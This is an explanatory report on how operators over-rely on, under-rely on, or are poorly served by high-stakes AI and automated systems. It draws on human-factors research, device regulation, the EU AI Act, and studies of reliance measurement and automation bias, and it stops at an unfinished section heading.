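# Misuse, disuse and abuse of high-stakes AI systems

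## High-stakes AI systems and the idea of a use error

Misuse, disuse and abuse are three kinds of mistake people make with automated systems without intending harm. Misuse is relying on the system too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is designing or deploying it without regard for the people who must work with it. The classification comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of research on how people use automation at work. It applies equally to the AI systems that now help nurses, drivers, police officers and judges, where mistakes can lead to someone's death or loss of liberty.

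A hypothetical hospital ward can illustrate misuse, disuse and abuse. The ward has software that reads each patient's chart and estimates the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Misuse occurs one evening when a nurse finds a patient confused and clammy but sees a low score and decides not to call the doctor. The patient has sepsis. Disuse occurs the next night, when another nurse, who has answered thirty alerts and found thirty patients in no danger, closes the thirty-first without walking to the bed. This time the alert was right. The abuse occurred months earlier, when the hospital's managers set the software to alert on the faintest sign and sent every alert to whichever nurse was on duty, without asking how many alerts one nurse can answer in a night.

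### What makes a system high-stakes

An AI system is high-stakes when its errors, or its users' errors, can cause someone to lose their life or liberty. Such errors are worse when there is little time to catch them and little chance to undo them. A driver whose car steers towards a barrier may have only a second or two to react. A judge reading a risk score has longer, but if the score is wrong and the judge jails the defendant, a later ruling can't restore the weeks spent in jail. All high-stakes systems can cause severe harm, but they differ in how much time there is to catch an error and how far it can be undone.

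*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for device makers, gives a further, practical reason to start from severity. Engineers normally define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the agency noted that the probability of mistakes in use is very hard to determine, and that many are discovered only when somebody simulates the device's use and watches. It therefore treats the severity of the possible harm as the better guide to which mistakes a manufacturer must design out.

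The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a wider range of harms. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "serious incident" to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A fire in an empty warehouse could therefore qualify under the Act, although it would not make the AI system involved high-stakes in the narrower sense.

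The operator of an AI system is the person who works with its output, such as a driver, nurse, judge or police officer. The developer is the organisation that designs and builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it into service and sets the rules for its use. On the invented ward, these are the nurses, the software company and the hospital. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a Georgetown University study of AI incidents, that one company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, but if it built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer would be the deployer.

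The AI Act's terms differ from these definitions. Its "provider" is roughly the developer. Its "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors, so a nurse who uses an AI system at work is not an operator under the Act. Its "deployer" excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private motorist with a driver-assistance system is neither a deployer nor an operator under the Act, although he is the operator in the sense that matters for misuse and disuse.

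### Use error, not user error

When the second nurse closes the correct alert, safety engineers avoid calling it "user error". In 1995 William Hyman published an editorial titled "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error" in *Medical Device & Diagnostic Industry*, a trade magazine for device makers. John Bethune, then the magazine's editor, retold the argument two decades later in *24×7*, a magazine for technicians who maintain hospital equipment. Hyman wanted manufacturers to stop blaming the user and ask how usable the device was.

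An investigator who treats the mistake as a "use error" rather than a "user error" doesn't stop at the nurse, where the natural remedy would be to retrain or discipline her. The investigator can also ask how many alerts she had answered that night, what the screen showed her and who chose the settings, and can consider the next nurse on the rota, who faces the same screen. On its *Human Factors* page on reporting, the FDA tells hospitals that a poorly designed device, or a situation that promoted incorrect use, may have led to the error, and that other users may repeat it with similar or worse results.

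Bethune complained that people still blamed users for bad design twenty years after the editorial, and his own interviews support this. Kelly Wright of Crothall Healthcare stressed to him how much human factors matter, but also mentioned that his team reports "user error" as a statistic and is contractually required to reduce the number.

The medical-device field formally adopted Hyman's phrase. The FDA's 2016 guidance defines a use error as something the user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. The result must also differ from what the user expected, must not be caused solely by device failure, and must have led to harm or been able to. Two parts of this definition matter for AI. First, it includes omissions, so a nurse who fails to call the doctor can commit a use error, as can one who presses the wrong button. Second, a wrong output from the software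 does not rule out a use error, because the user's acceptance of that output may be part of the error.

This definition, though, judges users by the manufacturer's expectations, which may be unreasonable. If a company expects a nurse to examine a patient after each of several hundred alerts, every nurse on the ward will commit use errors. The FDA is aware of this problem. Its list of sources of use-related hazards includes uses that the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not consider, and inappropriate uses that the manufacturer anticipated but did nothing about.

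Some safety researchers would go further and drop the word "error". Erik Hollnagel has argued since the 1980s that people tend to call an action an error only when the result is bad. In his view, the same variation in how people do their everyday work makes things go right most of the time and wrong occasionally. If the second nurse's thirty-first alert had been false like the others, nobody would have called her decision a mistake. The FDA's wording partly answers this objection, because it counts acts that could have caused harm as well as acts that did. But there is still a risk of judging an operator by an outcome she could not foresee, and the same risk applies to any claim of misuse or disuse.

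### The 1997 classification

Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center published their paper in the journal *Human Factors*. They observed that most writing on automation dealt with technical matters such as sensors, controls and software, and they wrote instead about what people do with the finished machine. The paper reviews theoretical, empirical and analytical work by many researchers, so its categories rest on a broad literature, and no single experiment tests them as a set.

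*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an unsigned summary last updated in June 2026, describes a paper that defined automation as a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. The paper drew on aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine, and treated automation as a matter of degree. On that view, software that only recommends and leaves the decision to a person is still automation.

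Most high-stakes AI systems fit the definition. Nurses, for example, judged which patients were getting worse long before software did. The definition fits less well where a system does something that no person ever did, such as recalculating the risk of every patient on a ward each minute. The paper also predates modern machine learning, so it could not have covered systems whose behaviour even their developers struggle to explain. Its account of how people relate to a machine that is usually right still applies, because that relationship depends little on how the machine reaches its output.

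The paper defines four terms, three of which name errors. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk all affect this decision, but they interact, and individuals differ so much that it is difficult to predict what any one operator will do. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause, according to the paper. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate functions, and managers implement that automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, consisting of whatever tasks are left over.

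Operators commit misuse and disuse at the moment of use, by relying on the system too much or too little. Designers and managers commit abuse, often long before, and they may never see the ward, cockpit or courtroom where its effects appear. Parasuraman and Riley claimed that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. In the invented ward, managers who flood a nurse with alerts teach her to close them. If they had instead told her to act only on the score, they would have taught her to stop looking at the patient. Their claim allows for misuse without abuse, but it gives an investigator who has found an operator's mistake a reason to look at the decisions that came before it.

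Other researchers soon adopted the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for how operators use automation. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) used them in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, to summarise the field's findings that operators often rely too heavily on automated aids (misuse) and often under-use them (disuse). Lee and See (2004) gave an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

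### What others mean by misuse and abuse

Outside this research tradition, the same words often mean something else. In much writing on AI policy, "misuse" is deliberate. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as examples. Hoffmann defines AI misuse as using a system for harm against its developers' intentions. In one of her cases, users of the forum 4chan made hateful voice impersonations of celebrities with a commercial speech model in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids the ambiguity by referring to both "intentional misuse" and "unintentional misuse" in its AI principles, as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

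Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 recorded incidents and then checked them against a random set of 200. Three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular setting. Misuse and disuse in the 1997 sense would mostly fall under human oversight, and abuse mostly under integration harm. But she concedes that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and the worst cases of abuse lie there. She also warns that her source, a database built on press reports, over-represents attention-grabbing incidents and may undercount integration harm.

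The AI Act has its own term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission's text defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It does not require bad intent. Because misuse is judged against the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, overreliance is hard to classify. The first nurse used a sepsis score to judge the risk of sepsis, as its maker intended. Whether she departed from the intended purpose probably depends on whether the instructions also told her to examine the patient. The answer matters less for human oversight, because the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the oversight of high-risk systems to address risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

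The main distinction in medical-device standards is between use error and "abnormal use". The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020) counts use errors as part of normal use, so a manufacturer must expect them and design for them. Abnormal use, such as sabotage or reckless use, is a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the user interface. A manufacturer that follows the standard must assess and reduce the risks of use error, but the standard's process can only identify the risks of abnormal use.

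Under an older edition, IEC's *Medical devices* (2014), the responsible organisation as well as the user could commit abnormal use, which brings the term closer to abuse by a deployer. That edition's scope excluded clinical decision-making, which is what the first nurse got wrong. The scope of the 2020 edition no longer includes that exclusion.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, does not follow this division. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, resembles the AI Act's and covers both intentional and unintentional acts. The institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator because they distract people. The technician's act looks much more like disuse in the vocabulary of 1997.

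The meaning of "abuse" also changes. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* describes the FDA's idea of abnormal use as occurring when a user "abuses or sabotages" a device, which is the everyday sense of abuse. Parasuraman and Riley instead use the word for something designers and managers do to the operator's work.

Another invented case can be used to compare the schemes. After a night of false alerts, a nurse ignores the instructions and switches off the sepsis alerts for the rest of her shift, and a patient with sepsis goes unnoticed.

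| Scheme | Likely label | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Riley | Disuse, with abuse behind it | She neglected a system that would have helped; managers chose the settings |
| FDA, 2016 guidance | Use error, or abnormal use if reckless | Whether better design could reasonably have prevented the act |
| IEC, 2020 standard | Abnormal use, or use error | Whether the manufacturer could still have reduced the risk through the interface |
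| ISO 14971, as the Johner Institute quotes it | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Whether people predictably behave this way |
| AI Act, in the European Commission's text | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The intended purpose and conditions of use that the provider set |
| Hoffmann | Failure of human oversight | She meant no harm, so this is not "AI misuse" |

The rows for the two device regimes are the least certain. The nurse acted deliberately, which points to abnormal use. But if the manufacturer could have reduced the number of false alerts or let her silence them for an hour, it still had ways to control the risk. This matters because a manufacturer that looks only at her intention will classify the event as abnormal use and leave the interface unchanged.

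The rest of this report uses each of the following terms in only one sense. A use error is a harmful act or omission in using a system, explained at least partly by the circumstances of use and not only by the person. Misuse, or overreliance, means relying on a system more than is warranted. Disuse means ignoring, underusing or switching off a system when relying on it was warranted. Abuse means designing or deploying a system without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. Malicious use means deliberately using a system to do harm, even where the policy literature uses another term. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" and "abnormal use" keep the meanings that the AI Act and the device standards give them.

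## When relying on a system is a mistake, and when ignoring it is

Before calling an operator's choice misuse or disuse, an investigator needs a test of when relying on a system is warranted. Dzindolet and colleagues gave one in their 2001 Army report. In their account, a rational operator relies on an automated aid when this maximises gains or minimises losses, and otherwise relies on her own judgement. Disuse is ignoring the aid when she should rely on it, and misuse is following it when she should not.

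An operator can't know in advance which choice will turn out better, so she has to compare expected losses. To find the expected loss of a choice, she multiplies the cost of each possible bad result by its probability and adds up the products. She should rely on the system when

expected loss of relying < expected loss of not relying

with both sides worked out from what she could know at the time.

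The nurse on the invented ward found a confused, clammy patient with a low sepsis score. Suppose that calling the doctor counts as 1 unit of harm, that missing a case of sepsis counts as 500, and that the doctor always recognises sepsis. If one in 1,000 patients with a low score has sepsis, trusting a low score does 0.5 units of harm on average. That is less than the harm of a call, so a nurse with no other information should trust the score. But if one in 20 low-scoring patients who are also confused and clammy has sepsis, trusting the score for these patients does 25 units of harm on average, while a call still does 1. Not calling is then misuse, even though the score is right for 19 in 20 such patients.

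If an automated aid makes fewer mistakes than the person using it, and the mistakes are of the same kind, higher stakes strengthen the case for relying on it. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that severe penalties for failure would instead make people work harder and rely less on the aid, and they suspected that disuse might be the bigger problem in combat. Some Gulf War soldiers told interviewers that they had turned off their automated systems. Under the expected-loss test, that was reasonable only if the soldiers did better without the systems.

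### Three sources of error

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, traced misuse and disuse to three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise she can choose between the automated and the manual option. A nurse makes this error if she believes that only a high score entitles her to call the doctor. In an appraisal error, the operator sees both options but misjudges how good one or both are. In an action error, the operator knows which option has the better expected result but chooses the other.

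Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people appraise an aid by comparing its ability with their own. If so, making an aid more reliable will not increase its use until operators think it is better than they are. The researchers also found that people expect machines to perform well. Before a task that involved spotting a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs, they told some participants that software would help them and others that a previous participant would, and warned both groups that the help was imperfect. On average, participants expected about 14 errors from the software and 46 from the person.

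People who expected a system to perform well did not always rely on it. In related experiments, students saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second and gave their answer before they saw the software's. They then chose whether their own answers or the software's would earn them cafeteria coupons, worth 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had learned that the software had performed far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of participants explained that they trusted the software less than themselves. Later work by the same group found that disuse fell when people received feedback showing that the software performed better, which suggests that at least part of the problem was how people judged the software's performance against their own.

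An accurate appraisal takes more than the right overall level of trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not settle it, because an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on. They describe how well trust matches a system's real capability in three ways:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.
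- Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.
- Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system.

A nurse's trust in a system can be well calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups of patients. If a sepsis score is right for 99 per cent of medical patients but only 80 per cent of surgical patients, a nurse who trusts it according to its average accuracy will trust it too much for surgical patients and too little for medical patients.

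Action errors, which later researchers call "intent errors", are harder to explain because the operator already knows the better option. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, hypothesised that operators compete with the machine, and that the more they have invested in their unaided performance, the less willing they are to use the machine. Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, studied intent errors in simulated firing decisions with an aid that never erred, so operators could never improve their odds by ignoring it.

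Such choices may not always be errors. In the coupon experiments, about 17 per cent of participants with an automated aid said they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student thought it "more 'fair'" to earn coupons by her own performance. She was the one who stood to lose coupons, so she may have been perfectly rational. A nurse who overrides a better system out of professional pride is in a different position, because any harm falls on the patient.

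### When a check is worth its cost

An operator can use a system's output and still check it. In a master's thesis built around a simulated airport security task, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) separated the decision to use an automated system from the decision to monitor it for errors. Operators can make either decision badly, and the expected-loss test applies to both.

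The expected value of a check is the probability that the system has made an error, times the probability that the check catches it, times the cost of an uncaught error. Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 cases, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and an uncaught error costs 10,000 times as much as a check. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8 times its cost. An operator who skips it is misusing the system, even though more than 999 in every 1,000 checks will find no error.

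Not checking becomes reasonable when the result falls below 1. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others.

| Change | Calculation | Value of a check, as a multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 | 8 |
| The system errs once in 8,000 cases | 0.000125 × 0.8 × 10,000 | 1 |
| The system errs once in 20,000 cases | 0.00005 × 0.8 × 10,000 | 0.4 |
| A check catches 5 per cent of errors | 0.001 × 0.05 × 10,000 | 0.5 |
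| An uncaught error costs 1,000 times a check | 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000 | 0.8 |

When a check catches only 5 per cent of errors, the operator may reasonably skip it, but that doesn't make the system any safer. Each error still costs ten times as much as a check, and almost nothing stops it. Only the developer or the deployer can fix this, by improving the check or the system.

The calculation also assumes that checking does no harm. Suppose the operator wrongly overturns one correct output in 1,000, and each such mistake does as much harm as an uncaught error. The expected loss from these mistakes is about 10 times the burden of a check, which is more than the 8 she gains by checking. Even conscientious checking can therefore make things worse when the system is much more accurate than the person checking it.

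The operator can also check some cases and not others. Suppose the system errs once in 10,000 cases, so checking every case recovers only 0.8 times what it costs. If half of the errors fall among the 5 per cent of cases that look unusual, the error rate among those is one in 1,000, and checking them is again worth 8 times its cost. Checking the rest is worth about 0.4 times its cost, so the operator should check only the unusual cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of the same policy. Automatic exposure on a camera is usually accurate but can err in snow, so experienced photographers often override it there.

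### Judging the decision or the outcome

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether a person relies on an AI system appropriately. "Outcome-graded" reliance is appropriate if she accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. "Strategy-graded" reliance is appropriate if she accepts advice when the system is expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

They prefer to judge reliance by the operator's strategy rather than by the outcome, and their examples are persuasive. In one, a system recommends approving two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the loan officer was right to follow the advice once and wrong to follow it once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. In another, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time follows a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the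 time. Following the system was sensible even if it turns out to be wrong on that occasion. An operator who has good reason to follow advice has not committed misuse if the advice turns out to be wrong.

For high-stakes systems, their definition should be amended to compare the expected harm of each choice. They say that the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct, but that holds only if all errors are equally harmful. The low sepsis score was 95 per cent likely to be correct for the confused patient, but the nurse should still have called the doctor, because missing a case of sepsis would do much more harm than making an unnecessary call.

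Judging by the evidence can also be harsher than judging by the outcome. The second nurse closed her thirty-first alert after thirty false ones. Most alerts for a rare condition are false, so her experience was unsurprising, and it was weak evidence that the next alert would be false. If one alert in 20 were true, a run of thirty false ones would still occur about a fifth of the time. Suppose that missing a case is 500 times as bad as walking to the bed, and that she would recognise sepsis when she got there. Then she should go whenever the chance of sepsis is above one in 500. Closing the alert was disuse, and would have been even if the patient had been well. This partly answers Hollnagel's complaint that people call an action an error only when the result is bad.

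However, whether the nurse is wrong to skip the walk depends partly on what other patients who need her at that moment would lose while she is away. When there are too many alerts and too few nurses, closing one unread may be her best option. In that case, the mistake is abuse by the managers who arranged the work.

Some operators cannot tell good output from bad. Their checks catch almost no errors, so their only real choice is whether to follow the system always or never. Always following it is reasonable if it does better overall than they do. Fok and Weld think this situation is common. They argue that an explanation of an AI system's advice improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. A highlighted path through a maze can be verified by tracing it to the exit, but a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction of reoffending doesn't let anyone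 verify the prediction.

Researchers compiled 29 experimental tasks in which people received explanations. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, person and system together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the explanation brought no clear benefit of this kind. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the theory that explanations help only by allowing verification, arguing that an explanation can also help indirectly, through its correlation with the prediction and the features of the case. But it also reports that empirical studies find little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

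An operator who has no time to check a system doesn't misuse it by failing to correct its error. For example, a driver who has one second before his car reaches a barrier may be unable to notice the error and correct it. His earlier decisions can still be misuse, such as switching the system on when he had good reason to think that it couldn't handle that road.

When judging reliance by the evidence, it is hard to decide which evidence counts. Fok and Weld list several kinds an operator might use, including the system's past performance, the details of the case and the recommendation itself. A nurse who never learned the score's error rate can't use it. If the figure was in her training materials, she is partly responsible for not knowing it. If the hospital never measured it, she can only go by what she has seen. It is therefore fair to judge an operator by what someone with her training,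 information and time could have known, and to hold the deployer responsible for any of these it failed to provide.

Outcomes are still useful evidence when there are many cases. One miss is poor evidence against a policy that should fail once in 1,000 cases, but ten misses in 1,000 would be strong evidence that the estimated failure rate was too low.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Most experiments nevertheless grade reliance by outcome, because the researchers know the correct answer to every case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. In 20 of these, participants made a decision, saw the AI system's advice, and could then revise their decision. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Ten studies labelled these combinations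 in what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional way, and ten followed a newer "appropriateness" view.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
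| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label |

The remaining two studies used a "dominance" view, which sorts the combinations by whether the system's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

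The appropriateness view leaves out cases in which the first decision and the advice were both right or both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses this kind of step-by-step scoring, explains that in these cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or reached her own conclusion. The remaining four rows give two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

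These scores can make a good policy look bad. Suppose an operator faces 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 60 per cent of them, while the system is right in 99 per cent. Their errors are unrelated, and she has no way to spot the system's mistakes. They will disagree in 402 cases, and the system will be right in 396 of these and she in 6. If she always follows the system, she gets 990 cases right, and her relative AI reliance is 100 per cent and her relative self-reliance is zero. If she follows it in a random half of the disagreements, both scores average 50 per cent, which looks more balanced, but she gets only about 795 cases right. The traditional view also counts every error she makes by always following the system as over-reliance.

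Dzindolet and colleagues also defined misuse by expected gains but measured it by how often participants erred when the aid was wrong. The probability of an error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. By that measure, a participant who sensibly followed a 90 per cent reliable aid every time would have appeared to show extreme misuse, with an error probability of 1 when the aid was wrong and 0 when it was right.

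The scores are still useful for measuring discrimination, meaning how well people separate good advice from bad. If the cases contain clues to the system's mistakes, a low relative self-reliance score suggests that participants missed them. But it is a mistake for researchers to treat the score as a measure of how reasonable participants were.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the system when it disagrees with her. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the correct probabilities from it and chooses the answer with the better expected payoff. The paper divides a real person's shortfall from this ideal into "reliance loss", which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and "discrimination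 loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a system and an operator disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases. In 60 of them the available clues favour the system, which is right in 57. In the other 40 the clues favour the operator, who is right in 27. Someone who always followed the system would get 57 + 13 = 70 right. The ideal decision-maker follows the system in those 60 cases and the operator in the other 40, and gets 57 + 27 = 84 right. The real operator follows the system in 70 cases and gets 72 right, 12 fewer than the ideal.

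Guo and colleagues split those 12 lost answers by working out the most correct answers anyone could average while following the system in exactly 70 cases, which here is 80.5. Over-reliance accounts for 3.5 of the 12, and following the system in the wrong cases accounts for the other 8.5. They then divide each loss by 14, the number of answers the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the system. This gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of about 0.61.

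Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the system too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the system less would therefore have helped little. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the human's answer.

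By the framework's definition, an operator neither over-relies nor under-relies if she follows the system exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, even if she follows it in the wrong cases. By the expected-loss test, she commits misuse in some cases and disuse in others, and on a hospital ward these errors affect different patients.

Appropriate reliance is harder to judge with conversational AI. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a person talking to a language model may never clearly accept or reject its advice, and that an answer can be partly right. They suggest tracking the model's influence over a whole conversation and planting errors to see who notices. For questions with no agreed answer, they would define overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome.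 This definition has the same flaw as grading by outcome, because a patient who follows excellent medical advice and recovers poorly would have over-relied, while one who follows terrible advice and gets lucky would not. Their broader definition, relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, avoids this problem.

Little of this evidence comes from people doing their own jobs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI system. The calculations also require a record of what the person would have decided without the system. A nurse who sees the score as soon as she opens the chart leaves no such record, so anyone investigating her decision has to reconstruct what she knew and what else she could have done.

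## Misuse: why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Checking a reliable system can be worth the effort even though almost every check finds nothing, but people are bad at keeping it up. Psychologists have studied why since the early 1990s, first in flight simulators and later with radiologists and other physicians. They have found several separate causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

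### Monitoring alongside other work

Complacency means monitoring a system poorly because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured its effects in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a flight simulation kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system dealt with engine faults. When the automation sometimes failed to correct a fault, participants had to notice this on the gauges and step in. The automation's reliability stayed the same for half of the participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

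Participants whose automation had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability noticed about 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. People caught most of the faults when they monitored the engine by hand, so the faults were not too hard to see. In a second experiment, participants had no task other than watching the automated engine system, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not its reliability varied.

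The combination of steady automation and other work made participants worse at catching errors. With two more tasks to do, they shifted their attention away from the gauges that seemed to need it least. A hospital that tests a sepsis score on nurses who have nothing else to do will therefore overestimate how many of the score's errors they would catch on a busy ward.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to the word "complacency". An operator with several instruments to watch should check the ones that seldom fail less often, and she will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that she checked less often than she should have, which a count of missed failures can't do. Judging reliance by its outcome has the same problem. But the objection has less force against the 1993 experiment, where even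 the more reliable automation left about one fault in eight uncorrected. An operator who misses two-thirds of failures that common is probably checking too rarely.

The experiment also leaves open whether higher reliability makes people worse at monitoring. Its steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the result is about unchanging reliability more than high reliability. The argument that higher reliability makes monitoring worse depends largely on how rare failures become.

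Suppose a system fails in one case in 1,000 and an operator handles 200 cases a month. On average she will meet a failure once every five months, and she has a 55 per cent chance of meeting none in her first three. She also can't judge the risk well from experience, because a run of 1,000 cases without a failure would occur 37 per cent of the time if the system failed once in 1,000 cases, and 90 per cent of the time if it failed once in 10,000. If she stops checking and never hears about the consequences, the system will look perfect to her however often it fails.

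Improving a system can lead to more harm if people stop checking it before it is good enough to go unchecked. In an invented example, a system fails in 100 of every 10,000 cases and its operators catch 80 per cent of the failures, so 20 get through. The developer halves the failure rate to 50, but the operators relax and catch only 30 per cent, so 35 get through. If the developer had instead cut the failure rate to 10, no more than 10 could get through even if the operators caught nothing.

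Language models used in medicine may now be right often enough that doctors stop checking them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests such models on real requests for specialist advice, reports that 66 per cent of American physicians use them. It also warns that the high accuracy of their answers can make doctors more likely to accept errors without noticing.

### Errors of omission and commission

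Many systems also recommend what to do, which creates a problem beyond monitoring. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence.

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that announced events and recommended responses, and some without. Everyone could see gauges that were always correct, and the researchers had told them so. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted,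 students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

The participants were students in a laboratory, with no lives at stake. But low stakes can't easily explain the first result, because students without the computer watched the gauges well, and its presence was enough to stop many others from doing so. The commission errors are harder to interpret. A student who followed a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and trusted the computer instead. More prominent gauges could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

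Professionals also make omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the readers met far more of them than they would at work.

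*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* found a smaller loss across an image set that also had an unusually large number of cancers. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7 per cent, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose by 28 per cent, and the mean time to read an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13. The missed cancers suggest that readers saved some of this time by skipping useful checks, though they may also have become more efficient.

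The balance of benefit and harm has been better in actual screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, that its sensitivity was 80.5 per cent against 73.8, and that it cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. A screening programme can find more cancers overall even if its readers become worse at finding those that the AI misses. Experiments that look only at the AI's mistakes measure a real weakness, but they can't show whether patients as a group are worse off. Some women may still be worse off with AI-supported reading, because readers working unaided would have found their cancers.

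### How far experience protects

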